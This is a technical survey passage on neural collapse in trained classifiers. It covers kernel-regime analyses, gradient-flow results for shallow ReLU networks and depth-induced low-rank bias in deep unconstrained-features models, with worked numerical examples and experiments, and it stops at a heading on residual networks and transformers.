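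By symmetry, A and the logits keep the simplex ETF shape. The margin reaches 10 after about 11 units of gradient-flow time. By then each feature has moved by only about 5% of its length, and features in the same class are still almost perpendicular to one another. The ratio of within-class to between-class scatter has fallen only from 10 to about 9.5, so the features show almost no NC1 even though the outputs look collapsed.

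Training with unpenalised cross-entropy eventually leaves this regime, because the weights grow without bound. In this example, the approximation breaks down at a margin of about 60, after more than 10²⁰ units of time. Under squared loss, the weights stop moving once the network fits the labels, so the features can stay near their starting values permanently.

The lazy regime also arises in very wide networks under certain scalings of the starting weights. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of the change in its weights, and the neural tangent kernel determines how it learns. This kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on two inputs with respect to its weights, so it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the implicit bias in this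 regime as a preference for the smallest-norm function that fits the training data, where the norm depends on the kernel.

As long as the kernel doesn't change, neither does the amount of scatter. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, wrote the NC1 measure, the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter, in terms of the kernel alone. The within-class scatter is the average similarity of an example to itself minus the average similarity within a class. The between-class scatter is the average similarity within a class minus the overall average. If the similarity is 1 for an example with itself, 0.6 within a class and 0.5 between classes, then with ten large classes the ratio is 0.4/0.09, about 4.4.

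Kothapalli and Tirer compared two kernels for infinitely wide two-layer networks on Gaussian data. One describes the features of the untrained network, and the other is the tangent kernel, which takes gradient descent into account. They proved that the tangent kernel's features are no more collapsed than those of the first kernel. A third kernel, which adapts to the training data, gave lower scatter. It approximated small trained networks reasonably well on linearly separable data, but could fail on unbalanced or harder data in higher dimensions.

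In real networks of finite width, the tangent kernel changes during training, and inputs of the same class become more similar under it. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, assumed that the kernel already has an ideal form, with one value for an example paired with itself, a smaller one for two examples of the same class and a still smaller one for two of different classes. Under squared loss, the errors then shrink at three speeds. With the similarities above and 100 examples in each of ten classes, the average error of each class shrinks 26 times as fast as individual examples' deviations from that average.

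The scatter within classes, H₂, obeys

dH₂/dt = −μWᵀWH₂,

where μ is a positive constant that depends on the kernel. Scatter at right angles to every row of W therefore never shrinks. Seleznova and colleagues found a conserved quantity that generalises balancedness, and when it is zero there is no such scatter. They proved that if the conserved quantity is zero and the features average to zero over the training set, all four parts of collapse follow.

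This result explains collapse only if one assumes the kernel's class structure. Kothapalli and Tirer object that the result does not explain why training would reach that structure, which contains much of what a theory of collapse has to account for.

Seleznova and colleagues also tested the theory on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with squared loss and weight decay. They used three common initialisation schemes and a wide range of learning rates. Most networks with high test accuracy collapsed, but some with comparable accuracy and almost no training error did not. Only the collapsed networks satisfied a relaxed version of the condition on the conserved quantity. Under each initialisation scheme, ResNet20 trained on MNIST collapsed at some learning rates but not at others.

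Large starting weights don't always lead to lazy training. In the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over the neurons, the features keep moving even when individual weights start at order one. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that in this regime, features have little scatter within classes at any point where the loss is small and the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is nearly zero. The theorem assumes smooth, bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

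## Two-layer ReLU networks trained on actual inputs

A two-layer ReLU network has to compute its features from the inputs, which the unconstrained features model leaves out. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) follows such a network under gradient flow with no penalty, from small starting weights to the limit of infinite time. The limit is close to neural collapse, but the features of each class lie on a line instead of at a point, and the class means are perpendicular to one another.

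### The network and the data

The network has h hidden neurons. Neuron j has a vector of input weights aⱼ and a vector of output weights vⱼ, with one entry per class. The logits for an input x are

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, aⱼ·x).

The ReLU is the function max(0, z). The feature vector of x consists of the h numbers max(0, aⱼ·x), and neuron j is active on x when aⱼ·x is positive.

Min and colleagues assume that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that any two inputs from the same class have a positive inner product and any two from different classes have a negative one. The cosine is at least some μ_s > 0 for same-class pairs and at most some −μ_d < 0 for different-class pairs. This strong assumption implies that a linear classifier whose weights are the class averages labels every training example correctly. Raw images violate it because their pixel values, and therefore their inner products,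 are never negative. Subtracting the mean image from every image can bring simple datasets close to satisfying it.

The starting weights are a fixed shape multiplied by a small number ε. Each neuron starts balanced, meaning that aⱼ and vⱼ have the same length, and gradient flow preserves this balance.

### Lines instead of points

For each class k, let uₖ be the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the inputs of that class is as large as possible, and let γₖ be that smallest inner product. Under further conditions on the start, and for more than two classes on the data, the theorem of Min and colleagues states that the normalised weights converge to a limit with three properties:

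- Every input x in class k has the feature vector sₖ(uₖ·x)φₖ, where φₖ is a unit vector shared by the whole class.
- The vectors φₖ have no negative entries and are perpendicular to one another.
- The classifier's weight vector for class k is proportional to sₖφₖ minus the average of all K vectors sⱼφⱼ. (With two classes and a single output, it is s₊φ₊ − s₋φ₋.)

The squares of the scales sₖ are proportional to 1/γₖ, which gives every class the same smallest margin.

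The class means are perpendicular because the ReLU makes every feature nonnegative, so no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. Perpendicular class means of equal length still satisfy NC2 after centring. But the lengths here depend on the data through sₖ and uₖ·x, and when they are unequal, NC2 holds only approximately.

In the limit, all the neurons that respond to class k compute multiples of the same linear function uₖ·x. The features of the class therefore lie on a line, and inputs with different values of uₖ·x get features of different lengths. NC1 in its original sense holds only if uₖ·x = γₖ for every input in the class. Min and colleagues point out that rescaling every feature vector to the same length would turn the line into a point.

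### Attractors and repellers in the plane

In one example, the network has a single output and is trained with the exponential loss on two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Each vⱼ is then one number, and its sign never changes. The positive class has the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 2), and the negative class has only the input (−2, 1).

While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every input, so all three inputs pull on the neurons with equal strength. The input weights then obey

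daⱼ/dt = vⱼg,

where g is the sum of the positive inputs on which the neuron is active, minus the negative input if the neuron is active on it.

For a neuron with a positive output weight, the average direction of the positive class is an attractor. When the neuron is active on both positive inputs but not on the negative one, g is (3, 2), which points in that direction, about 34 degrees above the horizontal axis. The neuron turns towards it from either side. The direction of the negative input, at about 153 degrees, is a repeller. Near it the neuron is active only on the negative input, so g points the opposite way and the neuron turns away.

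Neurons on one side of the repeller rotate to the attractor. Neurons on the other side rotate into a wedge between 243 and 270 degrees, where they are inactive on all three inputs, so their gradient is zero and they never move again. A neuron with a positive output weight reaches the attractor if it starts between −90 and 153 degrees, which is 68% of all directions, and otherwise ends up inactive.

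For a neuron with a negative output weight, the two class directions swap roles. Such a neuron ends at 153 degrees if it starts between 34 and 243 degrees, which is 58% of all directions. The network can never learn a class that has no live neuron. With ten neurons whose directions and output-weight signs are random, both classes get at least one live neuron about 95% of the time.

Once a neuron's set of active inputs stops changing, g is constant. The part of aⱼ perpendicular to g then stays fixed while the part along g grows exponentially, so a neuron that grows from length 10⁻⁶ to length 1 reduces its misalignment by a factor of about a million. The theorem requires a small initialization because it gives the neurons time of order log(1/ε) to turn before the outputs become large enough to change the pulls.

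Min, Enrique Mallada and Vidal ran a similar planar experiment with 50 neurons in an earlier paper, *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023). Under gradient descent, each neuron either aligned with its class or became inactive, and the loss then dropped sharply twice before approaching zero.

### The loss splits by class

After alignment, each live neuron is active on every input of one class and on no input of any other. This pattern is permanent because, from then on, training only adds positive combinations of the neuron's own class inputs to aⱼ. Under orthogonal separability, each such addition raises the neuron's pre-activation on its own class and pushes it further below zero on the others.

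The features of different classes now use different neurons, so they are exactly perpendicular. The loss becomes a sum of K separate terms, one for each class and its group of neurons. Within a group the ReLU no longer has any effect, so each term is the loss of a two-layer linear network trained on a single class.

Let the columns of A be the input weights of one group of neurons, and the columns of V their output weights. Margin maximisation makes the direction of VAᵀ converge to the rank-one matrix that maps x to uₖ·x times the best output vector for class k. The normalised weights are also balanced, so VᵀV = AᵀA. Then (VAᵀ)(VAᵀ)ᵀ = V(AᵀA)Vᵀ = (VVᵀ)², which has the same rank as V. So V has rank one, and by balance A does too. All the neurons in the group therefore have input weights along uₖ, and the features of the class lie on one line.

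The two-class proof combines earlier results by Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert on alignment and by Ji and Telgarsky on linear networks. Early in training, before the margins grow, the classes stop interacting, and the separate problem left for each class has only one possible limit. The unconstrained features model lacks this separation, and a KKT point there may be a saddle such as the flat cross, in which opposed classes share the same directions in feature space.

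In the planar example, the widest-margin direction for the positive class is (1, 0). The smaller of its inner products with the two positive inputs is 1, and no other unit vector gives a larger minimum. The neurons first align with the average direction, at 34 degrees, and then rotate slowly towards 0 degrees. If the initial weights are very small, the neurons are still at about 14 degrees when the smaller positive margin reaches 5, and at about 7 degrees when it reaches 20, after some 13 million units of time. The feature of (2, 2) is 3.3 times as long as that of (1, 0) at the end of alignment, and twice as long in the limit. Because of this difference in length, the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter ends at about 0.11 instead of zero.

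### More than two classes

With K > 2 classes, each vⱼ is a vector that can turn too, and its motion is coupled to that of aⱼ. The attractors are now pairs. In the kth pair, the input weights point along the average of class k and the output weights point along ẽₖ, the kth corner of a simplex ETF. Each attractor has its own region of starting points, and saddles lie on the boundaries between regions. Min and colleagues had no formula for these boundaries, so they assume that every neuron starts inside a smaller region defined by three conditions for some class k:

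- The square of the number of class-k inputs on which the neuron is active exceeds the sum of the corresponding squares for the other classes.
- Its total positive inner product with class k is more than twice its total with all other classes together.
- The cosine between vⱼ and ẽₖ is at least 1 − 1/(2(K − 1)).

For ten classes, the last condition requires a cosine of at least 0.944, or an angle of at most 19 degrees. Only about 6 in 100,000 random vectors in ten dimensions are that close to any of the ten corners, and every neuron must meet the condition, so ordinary random initializations don't satisfy it. For two classes, random initializations meet the requirements with high probability.

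The data also have to satisfy

X_max² / (X_min² μ_d μ_s²) < 2K − 3,

where X_max and X_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest inputs. For ten classes and inputs of equal length, this becomes μ_d μ_s² > 1/17.

K vectors can't all have pairwise cosines below the simplex ETF value of −1/(K − 1), so μ_d ≤ 1/(K − 1). Min and colleagues print the weaker bound 1/√(K − 1), which for ten classes is 1/3 instead of 1/9. The data condition would allow within-class cosines as low as 0.42 if μ_d could reach 1/3, but because μ_d is at most 1/9, these cosines must exceed √(9/17), about 0.73.

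The condition is even stricter for large classes. If all the cosines within each class equal c, the class averages have squared length close to c, and applying the same argument to them gives μ_d ≤ c/(K − 1). The condition can then hold only if c is above about 0.81. At that value, the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter in the raw inputs is about 0.24, so the data are partly collapsed before training begins.

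Min and colleagues believe that this condition is an artefact of their method. Their printed proof, however, needs a stronger one. To show that a neuron stays turned towards its own class, it compares two effects of the other classes' inputs, and the favourable one dominates only if

X_max² / (X_min² μ_d μ_s) ≤ (2K − 3)/4.

Since μ_d is at most 1/(K − 1), the left side is at least K − 1, which is always larger than the right side, so no dataset satisfies the inequality. A lemma used in the same step also omits a square root. According to the lemma, an output vector with a cosine of 0.944 to its own corner has a cosine of at most 0 to any other corner, but the true maximum for ten classes is about 0.22.

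The alignment proof for more than two classes therefore has a gap, although the theorem may still be true. The two-class case doesn't use this step. Min and colleagues also suggest an initialization that avoids it. Each neuron copies a random training example, with aⱼ proportional to the input and vⱼ proportional to the corner for its label, so every neuron starts out active on exactly one class. The later part of their alignment argument is sound, and it shows that each neuron stays active on only that class for any orthogonally separable data, without the extra condition. However, this initialization uses the training labels, and each class has to be drawn at least once.

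### Experiments with digits and ResNets

Min and colleagues tested the theorem on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, after subtracting the mean image. Most pairs of images of the same digit were then positively correlated, and most pairs of different digits were negatively correlated, so the data were approximately orthogonally separable. The network had 50 neurons. Its starting weights were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001 and were not exactly balanced. They trained it for 50 epochs with SGD, using a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,000 images.

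The output weights lined up with the three simplex corners, and the average input weights of each group resembled the average image of its digit. Three principal components, the directions of greatest variation, approximated the raw images with a relative error of about 61% and the trained features with an error of only about 0.2%, as expected if the features lay along three lines. The test was small, though, and used three of the easiest classes and starting weights that the multi-class theorem doesn't cover.

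In the other experiment, on feature lengths, Min and colleagues replaced the final linear layer of a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 with a two-layer ReLU classifier of width 1,000. The features entered this classifier either unnormalised or after LayerNorm or RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so all its outputs have the same length. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR10 for 50 epochs, with five runs per setting. RMSNorm gave markedly lower within-class scatter in the classifier's hidden layer.

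The experiment supports their conjecture about normalisation only indirectly, because it normalised the inputs to the ReLU classifier, whereas the theorem implies that normalising the features would produce points. Inputs of equal length can still have different inner products with uₖ.

### When a shallow network can collapse to points

Hong and Ling studied whether a two-layer ReLU network can map each class to a single point, which is a separate question from where training leads. They answered it for the global minimiser of a loss that penalises the classifier weights and the features but not the input weights.

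Perpendicular nonnegative class means can't share any active neuron, so each neuron responds to at most one class. For the features of class k to coincide, there must be a vector βₖ with

βₖ·x = 1 for every x in class k, and βₖ·x ≤ 0 for every other input.

If such a vector exists for every class, the network can build collapsed features from multiples of these K vectors. A wider network still needs all K of them. For collapse to lines, βₖ·x only has to be positive on class k, rather than constant. If the data are orthogonally separable, the class average works as βₖ.

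The condition holds if all the inputs are linearly independent and fails if the data are not linearly separable. It typically fails when the inputs have fewer dimensions than a class has examples. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 pixel values per image, so the condition imposes 5,000 equations on 3,072 unknowns. Such a system generally has no solution, and if this one has none, a two-layer ReLU network of any width can't collapse CIFAR10 exactly.

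Hong and Ling also studied Gaussian clusters with n examples in each of K classes. At any noise level, collapse is possible with high probability once the input dimension is slightly above n(K + 1)/2, which is about 27,500 for ten classes of 5,000 examples. Fewer dimensions are enough if the noise is small compared with the distances between cluster centres, but there must still be more than n.

A third layer removes most of these restrictions. If no two of the N inputs are parallel, a random first layer with a width of order N log N makes them linearly independent after the ReLU, and the remaining two layers can then collapse them. For CIFAR10, this width is about 540,000 times a factor that depends on the data.

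These results concern the best solution, and Hong and Ling tested separately whether SGD finds it. They trained two-layer networks for 100,000 epochs on two Gaussian clusters of 300 points each, whose centres were opposite unit vectors. With a noise level of 0.18, the NC1 measure fell below 10⁻⁴ for every input dimension except the smallest, 330. At noise levels of 0.8 and above, it stayed at about the same order of magnitude across dimensions, even where a collapsed optimum certainly existed. Hong and Ling suggest slow convergence or local minima as the cause.

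Their penalised optimum and the unpenalised limit of Min and colleagues can differ on the same data. In the planar example, the vector (1, −1/2) has inner product 1 with both positive inputs and −2.5 with the negative one, so the positive features can collapse to a point. Gradient flow without a penalty instead converges to the direction (1, 0), because it has a larger margin relative to its length, and the two positive features keep different lengths.

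### Orthogonal inputs under squared loss

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) describes a complete trajectory for squared loss. The network has one output, and its inputs all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. For these inputs, the values aⱼ·xᵢ can be anything and move independently for different examples. The model is therefore an unconstrained features model with a ReLU added, and the data matter only through their labels.

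When the starting weights are very small and balanced, training has four phases. First, the neurons stay tiny while turning towards either the label-weighted sum of the positive examples or that of the negative ones. The neurons aligned with the larger sum then grow until they fit the labels of those examples. Third, the weights stay near a saddle while the other group of neurons is still small, and then that group grows. Finally, the weights converge exponentially fast. As the starting scale goes to zero, the final weights approach the smallest-norm weights that fit the data, and the network computes the same function as one with only two neurons.

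In an illustration with two data points and 60 neurons, gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 took about 5,000 iterations to leave the saddle at zero and left the next saddle at around iteration 11,000.

Boursier and colleagues studied regression, but their limit also implies a form of collapse. If the labels are +1 and −1, all positive examples share one feature, all negative examples share another, and these two features are perpendicular. NC1 therefore holds exactly. NC3 doesn't quite hold, because their theorem excludes classes of equal size with these labels. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the classifier and the difference of the class means point about 6 degrees apart.

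The theorem requires at least one neuron that is initially active on every positive example and has a positive output weight, and at least one that is initially active on every negative example and has a negative output weight. With ten positive examples, only one random neuron in 2,048 meets the first condition, and the required width grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The starting scale must also be exponentially small. Boursier and colleagues expect narrower networks to fit the data too, but without reaching the smallest norm. *Convergence of the Gradient Flow for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that a width of order log n is enough to reach a global minimum with high probability on n weakly correlated inputs. Its main result is about the loss, not the arrangement of the features.

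In addition to its landscape theorem, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves that gradient flow on squared loss brings very wide networks in the mean-field regime to solutions with small loss and little scatter within classes (NC1). When the classes are well separated, the error on new data also becomes small. The result does not cover the angles between classes.

All of these trajectories are those of networks with one hidden layer. *Compressive Sensing*, a 2026 introductory text on compressive sensing and deep learning, describes extending early alignment to ReLU networks with more than two layers as apparently "widely open".

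## How depth changes the preferred solution

To study networks with more than one hidden layer, theorists have mostly gone back to treating the features as free variables, with several linear layers stacked on top. In this deeper model, gradient flow without regularization can end in arrangements other than collapse, some of which have a larger margin relative to their norm than collapse does.

### Several layers above free features

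*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) reports that experiments have found NC1 even at intermediate layers. In the extended pattern, called deep neural collapse, NC1 and NC2 hold in each of the last L layers, and the rows of each layer's weight matrix are combinations of the centred class means that enter that layer.

The deep unconstrained features model treats the features H as free parameters, like the original model, but passes them through L weight matrices instead of one:

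Z = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁H.

Here Z is the logit matrix, and L = 1 gives the original model. The layers have no activation functions between them, so the model is a linear network with L + 1 weight matrices and one-hot inputs. Each hidden layer has width d, which is at least the number of classes K.

Lyu and Li's margin theory still applies, with the same log 2 condition. The margin problem is now to minimize the total squared size of all L + 1 matrices while giving every example a margin of at least 1.

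For L = 1, collapse is the only local optimum of this problem. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues proved that collapse is still a local optimum but no longer the global one when there is a second weight matrix (L = 2) and at least six classes, or when L is at least 3 and there are at least four classes. Noise that helps training escape from saddles would therefore not guarantee collapse, because there are other local optima.

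### What an arrangement costs

The proof compares how much weight two arrangements need. Neighbouring layers become balanced in the limit, as in the shallow model, so the normalised matrices all approach the same singular values. A mode of size σ in the logits then requires a singular value of σ^(1/(L+1)) in every matrix. Squaring these values and adding them up over all the matrices gives the total squared size

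(L + 1) Σ σᵢ^(2/(L+1)).

With one example per class and a margin of 1, collapse has K − 1 modes of size 1, so its total is (L + 1)(K − 1). The competing arrangement extends the flat cross to any even number of classes by splitting them into K/2 opposed pairs, each on its own axis. It has K/2 modes, but each must have size 2 to reach the same margin, so its total is (L + 1)(K/2)·2^(2/(L+1)).

For ten classes, collapse needs a total squared norm of 18 and the pairs need 20 when L = 1. When L = 3, collapse needs 36 and the pairs only 28.3. Greater depth reduces the norm needed for large modes relative to that for small ones, because the exponent 2/(L + 1) shrinks. With four classes and L = 2, collapse still has the smaller norm, at 9 against 9.5 for the pairs.

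Collapse remains a local optimum because of the same exponent. To get from collapse to five pairs, the network would have to shrink four modes to zero. For exponents below 1, the penalty on a mode falls steeply only near zero, so a small step in that direction reduces the penalty too little to improve the objective.

Depth also turns some saddles of the shallow model into points where training can get stuck. In the shallow model, adding a small new mode that tilts the arms of the flat cross lowers the loss. With L = 3, a new mode of size 0.0001 adds 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the total squared size but can change the margin only by an amount of order 0.0001, so a small tilt no longer lowers the loss.

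### Low-rank matrices lose less norm

Garrod and colleagues explain the effect through matrix multiplication. Suppose each of the L + 1 matrices has a total squared norm of 1, spread evenly over r directions. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and multiplying the matrices raises it to the power L + 1. The logit matrix has norm r^(−L/2). Spreading the norm over more directions therefore makes each one shrink faster from layer to layer.

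With K = 10 and L = 3, collapse has rank 9 and a logit norm of 9^(−3/2), about 0.037. A rank-2 arrangement has a logit norm of 2^(−3/2), about 0.35, which is almost ten times as large. This advantage grows exponentially with depth.

A large logit norm doesn't guarantee a large margin, though, because using fewer directions also makes the angles between classes smaller. If ten classes lie in a plane, the closest two are at most 36 degrees apart, with 36 reached when the classes form a regular decagon. The table shows how the two effects combine for ten classes when every matrix has squared norm 1.

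| Arrangement | Rank | Smallest angle between classes | Logit norm, L = 3 | Margin ÷ collapse's margin, L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 9 | 96° | 0.037 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five opposed pairs | 5 | 90° | 0.089 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Regular decagon | 2 | 36° | 0.354 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 150 |

At L = 3, the decagon has the largest logits but a smaller margin than collapse, and the five pairs have the largest margin of the three. At L = 10, the decagon has by far the largest margin.

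Once the margins are positive, larger logits mainly make the network more confident, while the angles determine how clearly it separates the classes. A low-rank solution can therefore reach a lower training loss than collapse but be a worse classifier after normalisation. Garrod and colleagues suggest that this may make low-rank solutions generalise worse.

### The polygon at infinite depth

As L goes to infinity, σ^(2/(L+1)) approaches 1 for every nonzero mode, so the total penalty divided by L + 1 approaches the rank. The best arrangement must then have the lowest rank that still classifies every example correctly. With more than two classes, that rank is greater than 1. In a rank-1 arrangement, all logit columns are multiples of a single vector, and a class can be predicted correctly only if its entry in that vector is the unique largest or the unique smallest, so at most two classes can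 be.

Rank 2 is enough to separate the classes, and among rank-2 solutions the next term in the cost is lowest when the product of the two singular values is smallest. Garrod and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, the K class vectors are equally spaced on a circle. Their theorem covers only solutions in which the features of each class coincide, all features have equal length and the logit matrix is positive semidefinite. It does not show that training reaches this optimum.

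The polygon is also the best arrangement in a shallow model with only two feature dimensions. It belongs to the family of softmax codes, which *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) defines for the case where there are too few feature dimensions for the classes to form a simplex ETF. A softmax code maximizes the smallest distance between any class and the convex hull of the other classes. The deep model has enough dimensions for a simplex ETF, but depth still pushes it towards the solution of a narrower network.

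Garrod and colleagues found the polygon in simulations with L = 10. For each number of classes K, they reported five runs that ended at rank 2, and in all of them the angles between neighbouring class vectors were close to 360/K degrees. At L = 4, solutions of rank r had almost the same normalised margin as a shallow model of width r, which suggests that softmax codes of higher rank are the preferred solutions at moderate depth. To speed up these runs, Garrod and colleagues used a small penalty for the first 200,000 epochs and removed it for the last 100,000, so the runs aren't a pure test of training without a penalty.

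### Larger modes grow at the expense of smaller ones

An optimum at infinite time may matter little if training never gets near it, so Garrod and colleagues also followed the path. They used Hadamard initialisation again, under which only the sizes of the modes change. For matched singular values in all layers, the sizes obey

daᵢ/dt = (bᵢ/D)·aᵢ^(2L/(L+1)),

where bᵢ/D is the same factor as in the shallow equation, which returns when L = 1. For L = 3 the exponent is 1.5.

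Near zero, bᵢ/D is close to 1 for every mode, so a shallow model roughly keeps the ratios between its modes. In a deep model, the relative growth rate is about aᵢ^((L−1)/(L+1)), which is higher for larger modes. Garrod and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

For L = 3, the early equation implies that 1/√aᵢ falls at the constant rate 1/2. If two modes start at 0.0001 and 0.00009, the smaller is only at about 0.014 when the larger reaches 0.1, so the ratio between them grows from about 1.1 to about 7. If the smaller mode starts at half the size of the larger, the ratio grows from 2 to about 200 by the same point.

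The scale of the starting weights also matters, because larger starting weights leave less time for the differences between modes to grow. If the two modes start at 0.01 and 0.009 instead, their ratio is only about 1.4 when the larger reaches 0.1. In simulations of the equation with 16 classes and L = 3, runs with larger starting weights ended with a higher rank.

The slower growth of small modes changes where the path can go. For L above 1, the KL divergence from equal modes no longer has to fall and can grow without bound. One such path has 16 classes and L = 2, with the modes starting alternately at 0.2 and 0.1. The proof shows that if the modes alternate between two sizes whose ratio is above

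(K/(K − 2))^((L+1)/(L−1)),

the ratio keeps growing for ever. The bound is about 1.49 here, so a ratio of 2 is enough, whatever the overall size of the modes. The path ends at eight opposed pairs. This is a proof for a full trajectory, as in the shallow case, but of convergence to something other than collapse.

### When collapse becomes stable

Equal modes stay equal under the deep equation, but they are not always stable. Garrod and colleagues proved that small differences between the modes grow until the sum of all the modes passes

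(L − 1)(K − 1)/(L + 1),

and shrink after that. For L = 1 the threshold is zero, so collapse is stable throughout training. For 16 classes and L = 3, it is 7.5. With equal modes, this corresponds to a margin of 8, when the network already gives the correct class a probability of about 0.995. Collapse is therefore unstable during the whole stretch in which the network learns to fit its data.

Expanding the equation around equal modes shows that the relative difference between two modes is proportional to μ^((L−1)/(L+1))·e^(−μ), where μ is the average mode size. For L = 3, this difference grows by a factor of about 43 as μ rises from 0.0001 to the threshold at 0.5, so an initial difference of 0.1% becomes about 4%. The difference then shrinks, but with 16 classes it returns to its starting size only at a margin of about 87, which no training run would reach.

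Above a similar threshold, the opposed pairs are also stable, so the path can end at either outcome, depending on where it was when it left the early stage. In a simulation with 16 classes, L = 2 and random mode sizes, several modes had already fallen far behind when the logits began to grow sharply, and the path went on to a low-rank solution.

Hadamard starts can't show the full extent of the effect, because under them the logits need a rank of at least log₂K to label every class correctly. For 16 classes that is 4, so the polygon, which has rank 2, is out of reach. In simulations, the effective rank fell from 15 at L = 1 to about 4 in very deep models. (The effective rank is a smooth count of the modes, computed from the entropy of their shares. It equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero modes have the same size.)

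With ten classes, width 100 and Gaussian starting weights, the larger modes again pulled away from the smaller ones early, before the logits grew. Across five random starts at each depth, the final effective rank fell as L increased, but it varied between runs of the same model. At L = 3, one run ended close to collapse, with an effective rank of 8.9, and another ended at 4.3.

### How width counteracts depth

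Large width pushes training the other way. Garrod and colleagues extended their argument about small Gaussian starts in wide shallow models to any number of layers. In the joint limit of large width d and small starting scale ε, they proved that the initial velocity of the logits for one example per class is

dZ/dt = (L + 1)ε^(2L)·S,

where S is again the simplex ETF matrix. All K − 1 modes start to grow at the same rate, so larger modes have little lead to build on. If the differences stay small until the sum of the modes passes the threshold, collapse becomes stable and attracts the path.

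The theorem covers only the first instant, and its two limits have opposing effects. Greater width reduces the initial differences between modes, but a smaller ε gives them longer to grow. For L = 3, the differences grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the mode size, so if the initial modes are a hundred times smaller, the initial differences must be about ten times smaller for the model to end up equally close to collapse. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the model must be for a given ε.

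In simulations with ten classes, L = 3 and ε = 0.01, wider models started in a direction closer to the simplex ETF and were still closer after the logits had grown tenfold. Their effective rank was also higher after 200,000 epochs.

### Tests on image classifiers

Garrod and colleagues then tested both effects on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-20 with a stack of fully connected ReLU layers and trained the whole network together. They used no weight decay and batches of 10,000 images, to stay close to the gradient descent of the theory. They trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, and the networks reached almost 100% training accuracy early on.

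In one set of runs, the stack had a fixed width of 50 and from one to eight layers, with five networks per depth. With one layer, the effective rank of the mean logits was about 9, as expected under collapse. It fell as the stack got deeper, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In the other set, the stack had three layers and its width varied from 50 to 200. The effective rank generally rose with width.

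Among the 45 MNIST networks, those with a lower effective rank tended to do worse on test images. This fits the idea that low-rank solutions give up separation for confidence, but it is only a correlation, and the networks also differed in depth and width.

The tests show that the two effects survive in networks with ReLU layers and real inputs, but they don't cover the polygon or the trajectory equation. Most classifiers have a single linear layer after the features, and these networks collapsed in that case.

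### The same preference under a penalty

Researchers first found the low-rank preference in models with a penalty on the weights. For a given logit matrix, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to (L + 1) Σ σᵢ^(2/(L+1)), as in the margin problem. So when L is large, this penalty is also nearly proportional to the number of nonzero modes.

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) studies the deep model with ReLU activations, squared loss and a penalty on every matrix. For ten classes, its alternative to collapse assigns each class a different pair of items from a set of five, which has exactly ten pairs. In the intermediate layers, each class's feature is nonzero along two of five directions, one for each item in its pair. The last ReLU raises the rank from five to ten, which the network needs to fit the one-hot labels.

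This construction has a lower loss than collapse when L = 3 and there are at least ten classes, or when L ≥ 4 and there are at least six. The features of each class still coincide in the last layer at every global optimum, so low-rank bias conflicts with NC2 but not NC1.

Gradient descent reached such solutions in experiments. Súkeník and colleagues trained a ResNet20 followed by five fully connected layers, with ordinary weight decay on all weights. The class means in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, instead of 10. The weight decay was 0.08 and 0.04, compared with 0.0005 for the same datasets in Papyan and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Smaller weight decay or larger width tended to produce higher ranks and often led to collapse.

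Súkeník and colleagues attributed the low rank to the penalty. The results of Garrod and colleagues show that depth is enough to produce it, because training without the penalty also favours low-rank solutions in the limit of infinite training time.

### Why collapse persists

If collapse isn't the best solution in deep models, something else must explain how often it occurs in practice. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss surface, using cross-entropy and a penalty on every matrix. They proved that for linear layers, collapse is not globally optimal under the same conditions on K and L as in the later unpenalised theorem. But when the penalty is weak enough, some collapsed solutions are critical points where the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so gradient descent can settle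 there.

A solution of rank r can place its r directions in any orientation within each d-dimensional layer, so the set of equivalent solutions has dimension roughly proportional to L·d·r. Collapse has rank K − 1. As the width d grows, the ratio of the dimension of its set to that of a rank-r solution's set rises towards (K − 1)/r. When the rank-r solution arranges ten classes in five opposed pairs, r is 5 and the limit is 1.8.

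In simulations with L = 2 and ten classes, the share of runs that ended in collapse increased with width and tended to increase as the penalty got weaker. Garrod and Keating call the counting argument heuristic, and it has a gap, since a larger set of solutions need not attract more starting points. The later theorem about wide random starts supplies part of the missing analysis of the training dynamics.

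Their ReLU result is weaker. It requires at least ten classes when L is 5 or more, or more than 16 when L = 4, and it assumes that the ReLU doesn't shrink the average feature relative to the differences between classes. Still, when they trained a ResNet-20 with extra linear layers and a penalty on those layers and their input features, the logits had only four modes of noticeable size on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

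### Residual networks and transformers

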